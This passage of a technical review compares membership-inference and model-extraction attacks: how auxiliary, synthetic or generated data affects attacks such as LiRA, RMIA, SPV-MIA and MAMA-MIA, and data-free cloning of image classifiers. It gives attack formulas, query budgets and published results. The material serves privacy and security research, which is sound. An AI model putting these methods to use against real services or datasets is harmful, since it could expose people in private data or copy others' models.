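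For some targets, the choice of auxiliary data may make little difference to the attack. When Google's service sorted the shoppers into 20 styles instead of 100, the attack's precision even with real records was 59%, only three points higher than the 56% the crude attack would have had.

### The original attack in later tests

Jayaraman and colleagues retested the original attack on a related shopper dataset, using five shadow models and held-out data similar to the target's. At the attack's default threshold, precision was about 67%, and the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by close to 50 percentage points. If members and non-members were equally common, the attack must have flagged nearly all of the members and almost half of the non-members. Despite the good data, it produced more false positives than the attack with marginals did against Google's model.

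The retest by Carlini and colleagues raises a bigger doubt about the ranking. Even with 256 shadow models and images from the target's own distribution, the original attack found only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 8.4%. At a rate of 0.001%, the original attack found 0.0% and LiRA found 2.2%.

The original attack accounts for a record's class but not for how hard the record is to classify. Carlini and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each class did not help at low false-positive rates. An older attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues, which adjusts for each record's difficulty, found 1.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than five times as many as the original attack. Yet its balanced accuracy was lower, 56.3% against 59.6%. A ranking of attacks by balanced accuracy can therefore reverse at a low false-positive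 rate, and a ranking of data sources might too.

In the shopper comparison, the implied false-positive rates are 6.9% with real records, 25.6% with marginals and 6.1% with model-based synthesis. These are about 60 to 260 times the 0.1% rate that Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at. They argue that rates between 3% and 40%, which earlier papers often implied, are too high to be meaningful in practice. The comparison doesn't show which source would best identify a few members with near certainty.

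### How newer attacks might change the order

The source of the shadow data may make little difference to attacks that use only the general shape of the target's output. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) tested attacks that use either the three highest probabilities or all the probabilities in sorted order. Performance stayed almost the same when the shadow data came from a different distribution, and attacks also worked with a shadow dataset collected entirely from the internet.

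LiRA needs better auxiliary data, because its shadow models have to recognise real shoppers' styles reasonably well. This could favour model-based synthesis, since the target labels every synthesised record, and shadow models trained on those labels copy part of the target's behaviour. If the labels on the marginal-based records were unrelated to the products, shadow models trained on them would be useless for judging how hard a real shopper is to classify.

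But an attacker could also have the target label the marginal-based records. The shadow models would then learn from baskets of about the right size, with labels that reflect the target's behaviour, and marginals might again give the strongest attack. Under LiRA, the labelling method could matter as much as the source. A simple first check would be to measure how accurately the shadow models from each source classify real shoppers.

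RMIA, the attack that Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, introduced, uses auxiliary data in two ways. The attacker trains reference models, which play the same role as shadow models, and also keeps a set of population records for comparison. For each record x, the attacker computes

r(x) = (target's probability for the true class) / (reference models' average probability for it).

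The score is the share of population records z for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, a number the attacker sets at 1 or slightly above. Suppose the target gives a shopper's style a probability of 0.95 and the reference models average 0.60, so r is 1.58. If γ is 1 and 9,995 of 10,000 population records have a lower r, the score is 0.9995. A cutoff of 0.999 should wrongly flag about 0.1% of non-members, provided that the population records resemble them. (When the reference models have never trained on x, the attack first adjusts their average upwards.)

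Every tested record is compared with the same population records, so these affect the attacker's cutoff but not the order in which the tested records rank, apart from ties. The reference models determine that order. If the attacker uses synthesised records as the population, the cutoff will probably be too strict. The search selected those records because the target gave them a high probability. That probability comes partly from quirks that the reference models may not share, so the records' r values will tend to be high. Few real members would then exceed the cutoff, and the attack would again have low recall even if it ranked members well.

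### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-source comparison with LiRA, RMIA or another modern attack. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) comes closest. It removes the attacker's need for real auxiliary data, but it attacks programs that generate artificial datasets rather than classifiers.

A new comparison should include both LiRA and RMIA because researchers disagree about which is stronger. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA with any number of reference models, and finds two to four times as many members at low false-positive rates when there are only one or two. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found LiRA stronger when enough reference models were available. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that RMIA depended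 less on the number of shadow models but never did better than LiRA, whose performance levelled off at about 64 shadow models. The eight shadow models used in the original experiment would be too few to test LiRA well.

The shopper data alone would also be a poor test. With matching data, Carlini and colleagues' offline version of LiRA found only 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ran the offline attack, it found 0.5% with their baseline shopper models and 0.14% with models trained with stronger measures against overfitting. Random flagging finds 0.1%, so there is little room to see how much a worse source weakens the attack. On the Texas hospital records, the same offline attack found 24.6%. Those records have 6,170 yes/no features, so the hill-climbing search could work on them, though it would probably need far more queries per record.

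The experiment could run as follows.

1. Train several dozen targets on 10,000 records each, from both the shopper and the hospital data. Let half of them overfit and train the other half with standard measures against overfitting.
2. Build four pools of 30,000 records for each target: real records from the same population, real records from a different one, records sampled from marginals, and records synthesised by querying the target. The original shopping histories include the store chain, and the hospital records identify the hospital, so either could supply a realistic second population.
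3. Have the target label every record in every pool, so that no source benefits from better labels.
4. Train 64 shadow models on each pool and run the original attack, LiRA and RMIA.
5. Measure the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, overall and for rare classes. Do this once with a threshold from the target's own labelled records, which shows how well each source ranks people, and once with a threshold from the auxiliary data, which shows what an outsider could achieve. In the second case, also report the actual false-positive rate.
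6. Repeat the original attack with the unequal pools and numbers of shadow models that Shokri and colleagues used.

The test needs many non-members, because 0.1% of 10,000 non-members is only 10 people. The shopper data would leave more than 100,000 non-members. The researchers would own the target models, so they could easily make the millions of queries that model-based synthesis needs.

If model-based synthesis still found about half as many members as marginals did in step 5, with equal pools and the same false-positive rate, the synthesised records would explain the gap. If it matched marginals only when the threshold came from the target's labelled records, the attacker's problem would be setting the threshold. If the original gap returned only in step 6, it would have come mostly from giving one attacker less data.

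## What changes when the target itself generates data?

A classifier only scores the inputs it is given, so an attacker who wants artificial training records has to search for them. A generative model produces data itself, so the attacker can collect its outputs. For example, a hospital that can't share patient files may train a generator on them and publish the artificial patients it produces. A company may fine-tune a language model (train it further) on its own documents and let customers request text from it. These models' outputs also reflect how common each kind of record is, unlike records found by hill climbing on a classifier.

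The drawback is that the private records have already shaped these outputs, and the record under test may be one of them.

### Shadow generators

An attacker who has a released table of synthetic records of people may want to know whether a particular real person was in the private dataset used to generate it. The strongest attacks do this by applying shadow training to whole datasets.

1. Collect real records from the same population and draw many shadow datasets from them, each one record smaller than the private dataset.
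2. Add the tested person's record to half of the shadow datasets and a random other record to the rest.
3. Train a generator of the target's type on each shadow dataset, and have it produce a synthetic dataset.
4. Train a classifier to tell which synthetic datasets came from generators that had the person's record.
5. Apply the classifier to the released table.

The classifier needs a summary of each synthetic dataset. One standard summary counts the synthetic records that match the tested person on various subsets of attributes, such as age group, occupation and region. Someone with an unusual combination of attributes changes some of these counts noticeably.

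Step 1 is the difficult one for an outsider. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that large reference datasets are hard to get in most settings, including healthcare, and that data scarcity is one of the main problems synthetic data are supposed to solve.

### Synthetic records in place of real ones

*Synthetic is all you need*, by Florent Guépin and colleagues, tests whether the generator's output can replace the real records in step 1. The researchers used a 17-attribute sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales and the 15-attribute Adult dataset from the 1994 US census. Every private dataset and every released table had 1,000 records. They attacked two generators: Synthpop, which predicts each attribute using decision trees, and BayNet, a Bayesian network.

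For each dataset, they chose ten test records that were unusually far from their nearest neighbours. They ran the attack on each record against 100 generators, about half of which had been trained on that record, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The experiments compared three attackers. The first had real records from the same population, 50,000 for the British census and 10,000 for Adult. The second could draw unlimited samples from the target generator and drew 20,000. The third had only the released table, so this attacker trained a separate generator on it and built shadow datasets from that generator's output.

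| Attacker's data | Accuracy using counts | Accuracy using a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real records | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| Samples from the target generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| The released table only | 62.8% | 60.2% |

The neural network in the last column takes synthetic records directly as input instead of relying on counts. Both methods gave the same ranking. The attacker did 8.5 to 11.6 percentage points worse without the real records, and only about 3 points worse still without access to the generator as well. The third attacker is the most worrying, because anyone who downloads the table has the same data.

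But 62.8% is a weak attack. If it erred at the same rate on members and non-members, and 1% of the candidates were members, fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be members. The tested records were also unusually exposed. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, ran a similar count-based attack with plentiful real data on Adult and Synthpop. The attack's AUC was 0.79 for the record furthest from its neighbours and 0.67 for a record at the median distance.

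### Double counting

Guépin and colleagues suspected that poor-quality samples only partly explained the lower accuracy. If the tested person was in the private dataset, the generator's samples already contain a trace of that person's record. Shadow datasets meant to exclude the person therefore still contain the trace, and those meant to include the person contain both the trace and the real record, a problem the researchers call double counting.

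For example, suppose 2 in every 1,000 people share an unusual combination of attributes with the tested person, and the generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A release based on 1,000 records will then contain about 2 matching records if the person is not a member and about 3 if they are. The attacker sets the boundary halfway between the average counts from the two kinds of shadow generator.

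| Shadow data | Tested person | Count without the person | Count with the person | Boundary | Count in the release | Attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real records | Non-member | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Non-member |
| Real records | Member | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Member |
| Generator's samples | Non-member | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Non-member |
| Generator's samples | Member | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | Non-member |

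When the attacker uses the generator's samples, the boundary rises with the count, so the attacker classifies everyone as a non-member. But real generators distort frequencies, and the attack in the experiment combined 100,000 different counts, so some evidence of membership evidently survived. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all contain the same trace. The attack on BayNet performed about equally well with 5,000 to 100,000 samples.

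To measure how much the trace reduced the attack's accuracy, the researchers removed it artificially. Whenever the target generator had trained on the tested record, they trained a second generator on the same private dataset with that record swapped for another. The attacker built the shadow datasets from the second generator's samples but still judged the target generator's output. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 85.8% with counts, and from 63.3% to 81.2% with the neural network.

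A real attacker can't do this, because training the second generator requires the private dataset, and swapping the record out requires knowing that it is in that dataset, which is what the attacker wants to find out.

Surprisingly, 85.8% is also 8.7 points better than the attack with real records. Guépin and colleagues suggest that the samples may represent the private data better than other real records do, which seems plausible. In the example, the population average is 2 matching people per 1,000, but one private dataset might contain none and another five. An attacker who knows only the average can't tell whether a third match is the tested person or a coincidence. Samples from the second generator show roughly how many matches this particular dataset has without that person. The researchers call 85.8% an upper bound, but an attack method better than current ones could exceed it.

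They also suggest two possible remedies. The attacker could delete samples that closely resemble the tested person before building the shadow datasets, though the researchers warn that this may bias the datasets. In the example, deleting every match would lower the two shadow counts to 0 and 1, and the attacker would call everyone a member. The attacker could also average the classifier's answers over many subsets of the samples, which would reduce random error but wouldn't correct a misplaced boundary.

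### Attacks on generators that preserve marginals

No later attack appears to have solved double counting. Researchers have instead found attacks that rely less on the auxiliary data, or have stopped trying to simulate an outside attacker.

Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) take the first approach in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*. They attack generators that measure selected marginal distributions of the private data, often for two or more attributes together, and produce records that match those distributions. One of these generators, MST, links the attributes in a tree and measures the joint distribution of each linked pair, which makes 14 pairs for a table with 15 attributes. The generators also add noise to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller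 ε gives stronger protection.

The attack, called MAMA-MIA, first runs the generator 50 times on auxiliary records to see which marginals it tends to select. It then gives each tested record t the score

ζ(t) = Σ w_F · P_synth(F(t)) / P_aux(F(t)).

Here F is a set of attributes, such as age and income, and w_F is the number of runs in which the generator selected F. P_synth and P_aux are the shares of synthetic and auxiliary records that have t's values for those attributes. If 0.3% of the synthetic records but only 0.1% of the auxiliary records match the person's age and income, the ratio for that pair is 3. A high total suggests that the person was in the private data.

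With 1,000 private records and ε = 10, the new attack's average AUC was 0.61 against MST, 0.58 against PrivBayes and 0.61 against Private-GSD. The leading attack that uses shadow generators scored 0.60, 0.57 and 0.50, even with 4,000 shadow datasets. The differences for MST and PrivBayes are small compared with the variation between trials, which was about 0.1. But against MST, the new attack took 14 minutes of processor time, while the shadow-generator attack took 1.8 days.

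In the main experiments, the attacker's auxiliary data included the private records. Golob and colleagues repeated the test with the private records removed and found that the attack was not noticeably worse. That makes sense, because removing 1,000 records from about 200,000 barely changes the frequencies, which are all the score uses from the auxiliary data.

An attacker might therefore be able to use published tables instead of records. The 50 trial runs require records, but *TAMIS* (2025) replaces them by running MST's selection step, without the noise, on the released synthetic data. This recovers a likely tree and takes slightly less computation than one trial run. An attacker who combined this step with Golob and colleagues' score would need only 14 two-way tables for the population, and a statistics office may well publish some of those. Nobody seems to have tested this combination,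 and errors in the tables or in the recovered tree would weaken the attack.

This score involves no double counting as long as the comparison frequencies, P_aux, come from outside the generator. If the attacker computed P_aux from the generator's own samples, every ratio would be close to 1.

### Testing a generator without auxiliary data

ReMIA takes the second approach. The owner of the private data runs the test, which works as follows in its simplest form.

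1. Split the private records into two halves, train a generator on each, and produce two synthetic datasets.
2. Train a classifier to tell which synthetic dataset an artificial record came from. Continue until it can separate the two almost perfectly, well past the point of overfitting.
3. Give the classifier the real records and measure how well it can tell which half each one came from.

If the generators learned only general patterns, the two synthetic datasets would differ only by chance, and the classifier would do no better than guessing on the real records. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the synthetic data reveal something about the particular records used to train the generators.

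Scassola and colleagues needed two training runs for ReMIA, compared with 1,200 for the attack with shadow generators. ReMIA needed at most as many extra records as were used to train one generator, whereas the shadow attack needed about 20 to 74 times as many. They acknowledge giving up some realism in exchange. An outsider would not normally have two releases from separate halves of a dataset, or know that everyone they test is in one half or the other. ReMIA therefore reduces the data a tester needs, but it doesn't show what an attacker without auxiliary data could do.

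It is also a poor measure of risk for the most vulnerable people. Across generators and datasets, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the scores of shadow attacks on a record at the median distance from its neighbours, but only 0.17 with those of attacks on the most isolated record. Attacks on the most isolated record scored 16 points higher on average. The researchers work for Aindo, which develops synthetic-data software, and one of the generators they tested is Aindo's.

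Most shadow-model attacks still assume that the attacker has samples closely resembling the training data. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) calls this assumption strong and arguably unrealistic, but adds that attacks without such samples often perform worse.

### Prompting a language model for its own reference data

An attacker who targets a language model has a text and wants to know whether the model's owner used it for fine-tuning. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Predictable texts get high probabilities whether or not the owner used them, so many attacks compare the target's probabilities with a reference model's, as RMIA does for classifiers.

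Suppose the target gives one text an average log probability of −2.0 per token, and the reference gives it −2.6. For a second text, the figures are −1.2 and −1.3. The first text is more likely to be a member because its gap is 0.6, while the second text's is 0.1.

A good reference model should capture the subject and style of the private texts without having been trained on them, so it normally has to be trained on similar texts. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) get those texts from the target model.

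1. Take short pieces of public text, preferably on similar subjects. For a model fine-tuned on news summaries, these could come from another news collection.
2. Send each piece to the target as a prompt and save the continuation.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original base model on these continuations. This copy is the reference model.
4. Measure the text under test on both models and use the difference as its membership score.

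The full attack, SPV-MIA, replaces the plain probabilities in step 4 with a measure of how much more probable the text is under each model than slightly reworded versions of it, on the theory that a model gives a memorised text a markedly higher probability than similar texts. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities as well as its generated text, and must be able to fine-tune the same base model.

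The table gives the AUC of attacks on LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles (WikiText) or on one of two news collections.

| Reference model | WikiText | AG News | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no further training | 0.709 | 0.657 | 0.759 |
| Trained on public text from the same domain | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| Trained on the target's continuations | 0.913 | 0.885 | 0.919 |
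| The same, with the rewording score | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.937 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reference data. Across four models and the three datasets, the full attack found an average of 46.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with about 14% for the attack with public text from the same domain. Each evaluation had about 1,000 non-members, so a 1% rate means only about ten wrongly flagged texts.

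The prompts mattered little. Prompts from an unrelated domain reduced performance by at most 3.6%. The attack did about as well with 1,000 queries as with 10,000, and prompts of only eight tokens still gave an AUC of about 0.9. Longer unrelated prompts made the attack worse, presumably because they pull the continuations further from the private domain. Fu and colleagues recommend short prompts unless the attacker has text from the same distribution as the training data.

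Something like double counting could happen here too, because if the continuations repeat parts of the private texts, the reference model will also learn those parts, and the gap between the two models will shrink for members. The effect seems to have been small, since in a separate comparison the target's continuations worked only slightly less well than held-out text from the training distribution. One likely reason is that the reference model only has to estimate how predictable a text is, rather than represent the case where everything is the same except for one missing record.

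### How self-prompting fares in later tests

Later results are less impressive. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski ran the official SPV-MIA code on the same three datasets and three models, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members each time. They also tested the plain difference from the base model and a new attack of their own, EZ-MIA. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and model.

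| Attack | Needs the target's continuations | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain difference from the base model | No | 0.78 | 5% |
| SPV-MIA | Yes | 0.84 | 14% |
| EZ-MIA | No | 0.90 | 37% |

SPV-MIA found between 4.9% and 31.4% of members, depending on the model and data. On XSum, the plain difference from the base model had a higher AUC than SPV-MIA for all three models.

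Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned their targets for 3 passes through the data, whereas Fu and colleagues allowed up to 10, so their targets may have memorised less. But weaker memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the plain comparison with the base model did better than in the original experiments, where its AUC averaged about 0.70. SPV-MIA's advantage over that comparison fell from about 0.23 to 0.06. The models and test sets also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to the reference data.

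EZ-MIA uses only the tokens where the target's top prediction is wrong. At those positions, it divides the sum of the increases in log probability relative to the base model by the sum of the decreases. Fine-tuning on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens, including those the model still gets wrong, so members tend to have high ratios. Tokens that the target predicts correctly are less informative because both models usually give them high probabilities.

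Ilić and colleagues also tried different reference models with this score. They attacked GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) after fine-tuning it on XSum.

| Reference model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The target's own base model | 0.895 |
| The base model, trained on the target's continuations | 0.891 |
| The base model, trained on unrelated encyclopedia text | 0.864 |
| A smaller model from the same family | 0.789 |

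With this score, collecting the target's text brought no benefit. Having the right base model mattered much more, and an attacker can easily get it if the owner started from a public one. The test covered only one configuration, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so self-prompting might still help in others.

The owner's training method can matter more than any of these choices. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model on XSum, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, it found 1.5%. The difference was proportionally smaller for Llama-2, a larger model, at 99.0% and 17.6%.

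Medical text may also be harder for SPV-MIA than news. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) tested it on three newer models and got AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 on a news dataset but only 0.71 to 0.78 on patients' questions to doctors. An attack that uses only the target's error on the text, with no reference model, did almost as well on the medical questions, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77.

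Lu and colleagues also propose an attack that needs no reference data. They put an altered version of the tested text, for example one with some words masked, before the original and measure how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the original. The rise should be small for a training text, because the model has already learned most of what it can from that text. On the medical questions, this attack had an AUC of 0.94 against one model but 0.76 and 0.85 against the other two.

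To set a threshold for any of these attacks, an outsider would need similar texts that the owner could not have trained on, such as ones written after the model's release. The target's own continuations would be a poor substitute, because a model tends to assign unusually high probability to text it has generated.

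## How does the source affect copying a model or reconstructing its training images?

To copy a model, an attacker sends inputs to the target, saves the outputs and uses them as labels to train a new model, the clone. The inputs make up the surrogate dataset. A competitor could sell the clone for less than the original, and an attacker could study the clone's parameters to prepare other attacks.

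Unlike a shadow model, a clone only has to give the right answers to new inputs. The target also labels any input the attacker sends, so the surrogate dataset doesn't need its own labels.

Researchers score clones on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the clone classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the clone and the target give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

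### Copying with photographs of other things

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested how close a surrogate dataset has to be to the target's training data. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier and a model that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. The attacker could use up to 50,000 different images and received the target's probabilities for each. The table shows the clones' accuracy.

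| Images sent to the target | Clone of the CIFAR-10 model | Clone of the house-number model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| House numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| House numbers, five of the ten digits only | not tested | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Target's own accuracy | 95.5% | 96.2% |

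The clone of the CIFAR-10 model was much more accurate when the source images were close to the training images. With CIFAR-100, it lost only two percentage points of accuracy. CIFAR-100 shows mostly different kinds of object, but both datasets come from the same large collection of small web images. The clone lost 29 points with house numbers and did no better than guessing with noise. These are the best results over several training settings. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) also used CIFAR-100 to copy a CIFAR-10 model, but their clone lost ten points, so the loss depends on the models and the training as well as on the images.

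The house-number model was much easier to copy. An attacker using CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles matched it almost exactly, and even noise produced a clone with 84.1% accuracy. Truong and colleagues attribute this to digits being simple to read.

Leaving out half of the digits barely hurt the clone, whereas a missing class ruined the shadow models described earlier. This is probably because the clone learns from the target's full probabilities, which may give a photograph of a 3 a small probability of being an 8. If the service returned only its top answer, an attacker with images of five digits would have far fewer examples of the other five.

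Truong and colleagues suggest that finding a good surrogate dataset for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary photographs, because an attacker can easily collect them and use the target model to label them. The claim is more convincing for rare medical scans or images from inside a factory.

More queries can also make up for less suitable images. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compares published attacks on CIFAR-10 models. In one earlier attack, on a target with 95.3% accuracy, the copy reached 90.0% with 269,000 queries using images of the same kinds of object, and 94.0% with 3.4 million queries using unrelated photographs.

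### Searching for disagreement

An attacker with no suitable images can train a generator to make them. Truong et al. and Kariyappa et al. developed similar versions of this "data-free" attack at about the same time. The attacker starts with an untrained generator and an untrained clone, then repeats three steps.

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images. The attacker sends them to the target and the clone, and measures how much the two disagree.
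2. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its images cause more disagreement.
3. The attacker generates several new batches, gets the target's answers and adjusts the clone to disagree less.

The generator keeps finding inputs that the clone handles badly, and the clone keeps learning the target's answers to them. Truong and colleagues measure disagreement on an image x by

L(x) = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|,

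where vᵢ and sᵢ are the raw scores that the target and the clone give class i before converting the scores to probabilities. A service normally returns only the probabilities. The attacker can approximately recover the scores by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of these logarithms, because the raw scores of the models that Truong and colleagues checked averaged almost exactly zero. This measure worked much better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Kariyappa and colleagues used. With 20 million queries, Truong and colleagues' clone reached 88.1% accuracy with the new measure and 76.7% with the divergence.

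Step 2 is the expensive one. To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of L, which shows how the disagreement would change if each colour value in the image changed slightly. The attacker can calculate the clone's part of this but not the target's, so they estimate the gradient from extra queries. They move the image a tiny distance ε in a random direction u and compute

estimated gradient = d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u,

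where d is the number of colour values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the disagreement rises, the estimate points along u, and if it falls, the estimate points the opposite way. Averaging over m random directions gives a better estimate but takes m + 1 queries per image. The attacker then works out how to change the generator's own parameters without further queries, because they have full access to the generator. Estimating a gradient for those parameters directly would mean working with millions of values instead of 3,072.

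Kariyappa and colleagues give the number of queries per round as

B · (N_G · (m + 1) + N_C),

where B is the number of images in a batch, N_G the number of generator updates and N_C the number of clone updates. Truong and colleagues used B = 256, N_G = 1 and N_C = 5. With one random direction, a round takes 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries. With ten, it takes 256 × (11 + 5) = 4,096. The clone trains on 1,280 new images in both cases, so the share of queries that train it directly falls from 71% to 31%. A budget of 20 million queries pays for about 11,200 rounds with one direction and 4,900 with ten.

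Truong and colleagues found that a single direction was enough. Their clone needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten. An estimate from one direction is very rough, but it shows which of two opposite changes increases the disagreement. When they randomly reversed the estimate half of the time, the clone's accuracy never rose above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, found that using fewer than ten directions made their CIFAR-10 clones worse, possibly because they measured disagreement differently.

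### What millions of queries achieve

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trains two clones and uses generators to find images on which they disagree. The attacker can calculate this disagreement without querying the target, so the method needs no gradient estimates and every query provides training data for the clones. It also uses eight generators instead of one, sends the target only the images from a larger batch on which the clones disagree most, and keeps a store of difficult examples balanced across classes.

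The table compares data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Target returns | Queries | Clone accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 89.9% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 89.9% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 94.4% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Top class only | 8 million | 89.3% |

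In Truong and colleagues' tests, the data-free attack beat a poor surrogate dataset but not a good one. Against a CIFAR-10 model, it produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 66.6% using house-number images and 93.5% using 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. Even against the simpler house-number model, two million generated images gave 95.2%, while 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave 96.0%.

The number of queries needed is a serious obstacle. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that services in 2023 usually charged about a tenth of a cent per query for the first million and less after that. At those rates, 50,000 queries cost about $50 and 20 million cost up to $20,000. With a budget of 250,000 queries, Rosenthal and colleagues' own clones of two CIFAR-10 models reached only 26% and 33%.

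Published query budgets can also be misleading. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce Kariyappa and colleagues' attack without the original code and got a clone with 45.6% accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the public code for another attack, IDEAL, sent 162 times as many queries in the CIFAR experiments as the paper counted. Truong and colleagues say their own figures leave out the queries they used to choose training settings. A real attacker without test images would have trouble choosing those settings.

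### Informative inputs and realistic ones

The hill-climbing search described earlier aims for realistic records, but a generator trained on disagreement is rewarded for images that the target and the clone classify differently. An image that the target classifies as a ship and the clone as a truck is useful for training the clone even if it looks like neither, while even a realistic image adds nothing new if both models confidently classify it as a ship. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generator's final images and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

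These images would be poor substitutes for training data in membership inference. The generator also keeps changing its output as the clone improves, so the images do not represent any fixed population.

But realism still helps, because the clone's errors matter most on the kind of input people will give it. Kariyappa and colleagues tested an attacker who had 100 real images from the target's training set. They also trained the generator to make images that another network could not tell apart from the real ones. The table shows how many queries the clone needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy.

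| Target | No real images | 100 real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | more than 30 million | 2.5 million |
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | about 0.65 million |

The generated images began to look like clothes, signs and cars. A hundred images are far too few to train a good clone directly, so they probably helped mainly by keeping the generator away from inputs that nobody would send.

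### Ready-made image generators

An attacker can now use a public image generator instead of training one. Oliynyk and colleagues made 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts such as "swan photo" and "black horse photo". They used up to 45,000 of these images to copy a CIFAR-10 model that had 93.6% accuracy and returned only its top class. They repeated the attack with images from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10.

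| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Stable Diffusion images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The generated images gave a usable clone with very few queries, but adding more of them helped less than adding more real photographs. Selecting images that were hard for the clone and different from those already used was more effective. With this selection, 10,000 queries gave 78.5%, slightly more than 45,000 gave without it.

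The gap between CINIC-10 and Stable Diffusion may partly reflect overlap with the target's own dataset, CIFAR-10. About 22% of CINIC-10's images come from CIFAR-10, and they may have remained in the attacker's pool.

These clones also started with parameters from a network already trained on ImageNet. A smaller clone trained from scratch reached 24.4% with 1,000 generated images and 67.6% with 45,000. The two networks differ in design, but much of the 66.1% in the table probably comes from ImageNet rather than the target's outputs. The pretraining also helps explain how a clone could reach 95.3%, higher than the target's own accuracy.

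Oliynyk and colleagues found that clones learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. With CIFAR-10 images and the target's own network design, a clone agreed with 98.4% of the target's correct predictions but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. Copying a good model therefore mostly means learning the task, and any data that teach the task can help.

An attacker who has only generated images can also overestimate the clone's quality. The clone agreed with the target on 92.9% of held-out Stable Diffusion images but only 77.3% of real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10 as the source, agreement was lower on the attacker's held-out images (77.9%) than on CIFAR-10 (89.6%).

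Other work with ready-made generators reports better results. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), a clone trained on images from such a generator reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. The second figure is close to the accuracy of Truong and colleagues' clone, which used a hundred times as many queries.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches Stable Diffusion's internal representation for images on which the target's probabilities are as evenly spread as possible, which is nearly the reverse of hill climbing. It also sends the target slight variations of each image, so the clone can learn where the target switches from one answer to another. The table shows how often clones agreed with a CIFAR-10 target that returned only its top class.

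| Source of the images | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion with the search | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Generator trained from scratch | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |

A ready-made generator should have an advantage early on, because an untrained one starts by producing noise. But by 100,000 queries, the Stable Diffusion attack led on only one of the study's five datasets, CIFAR-100.

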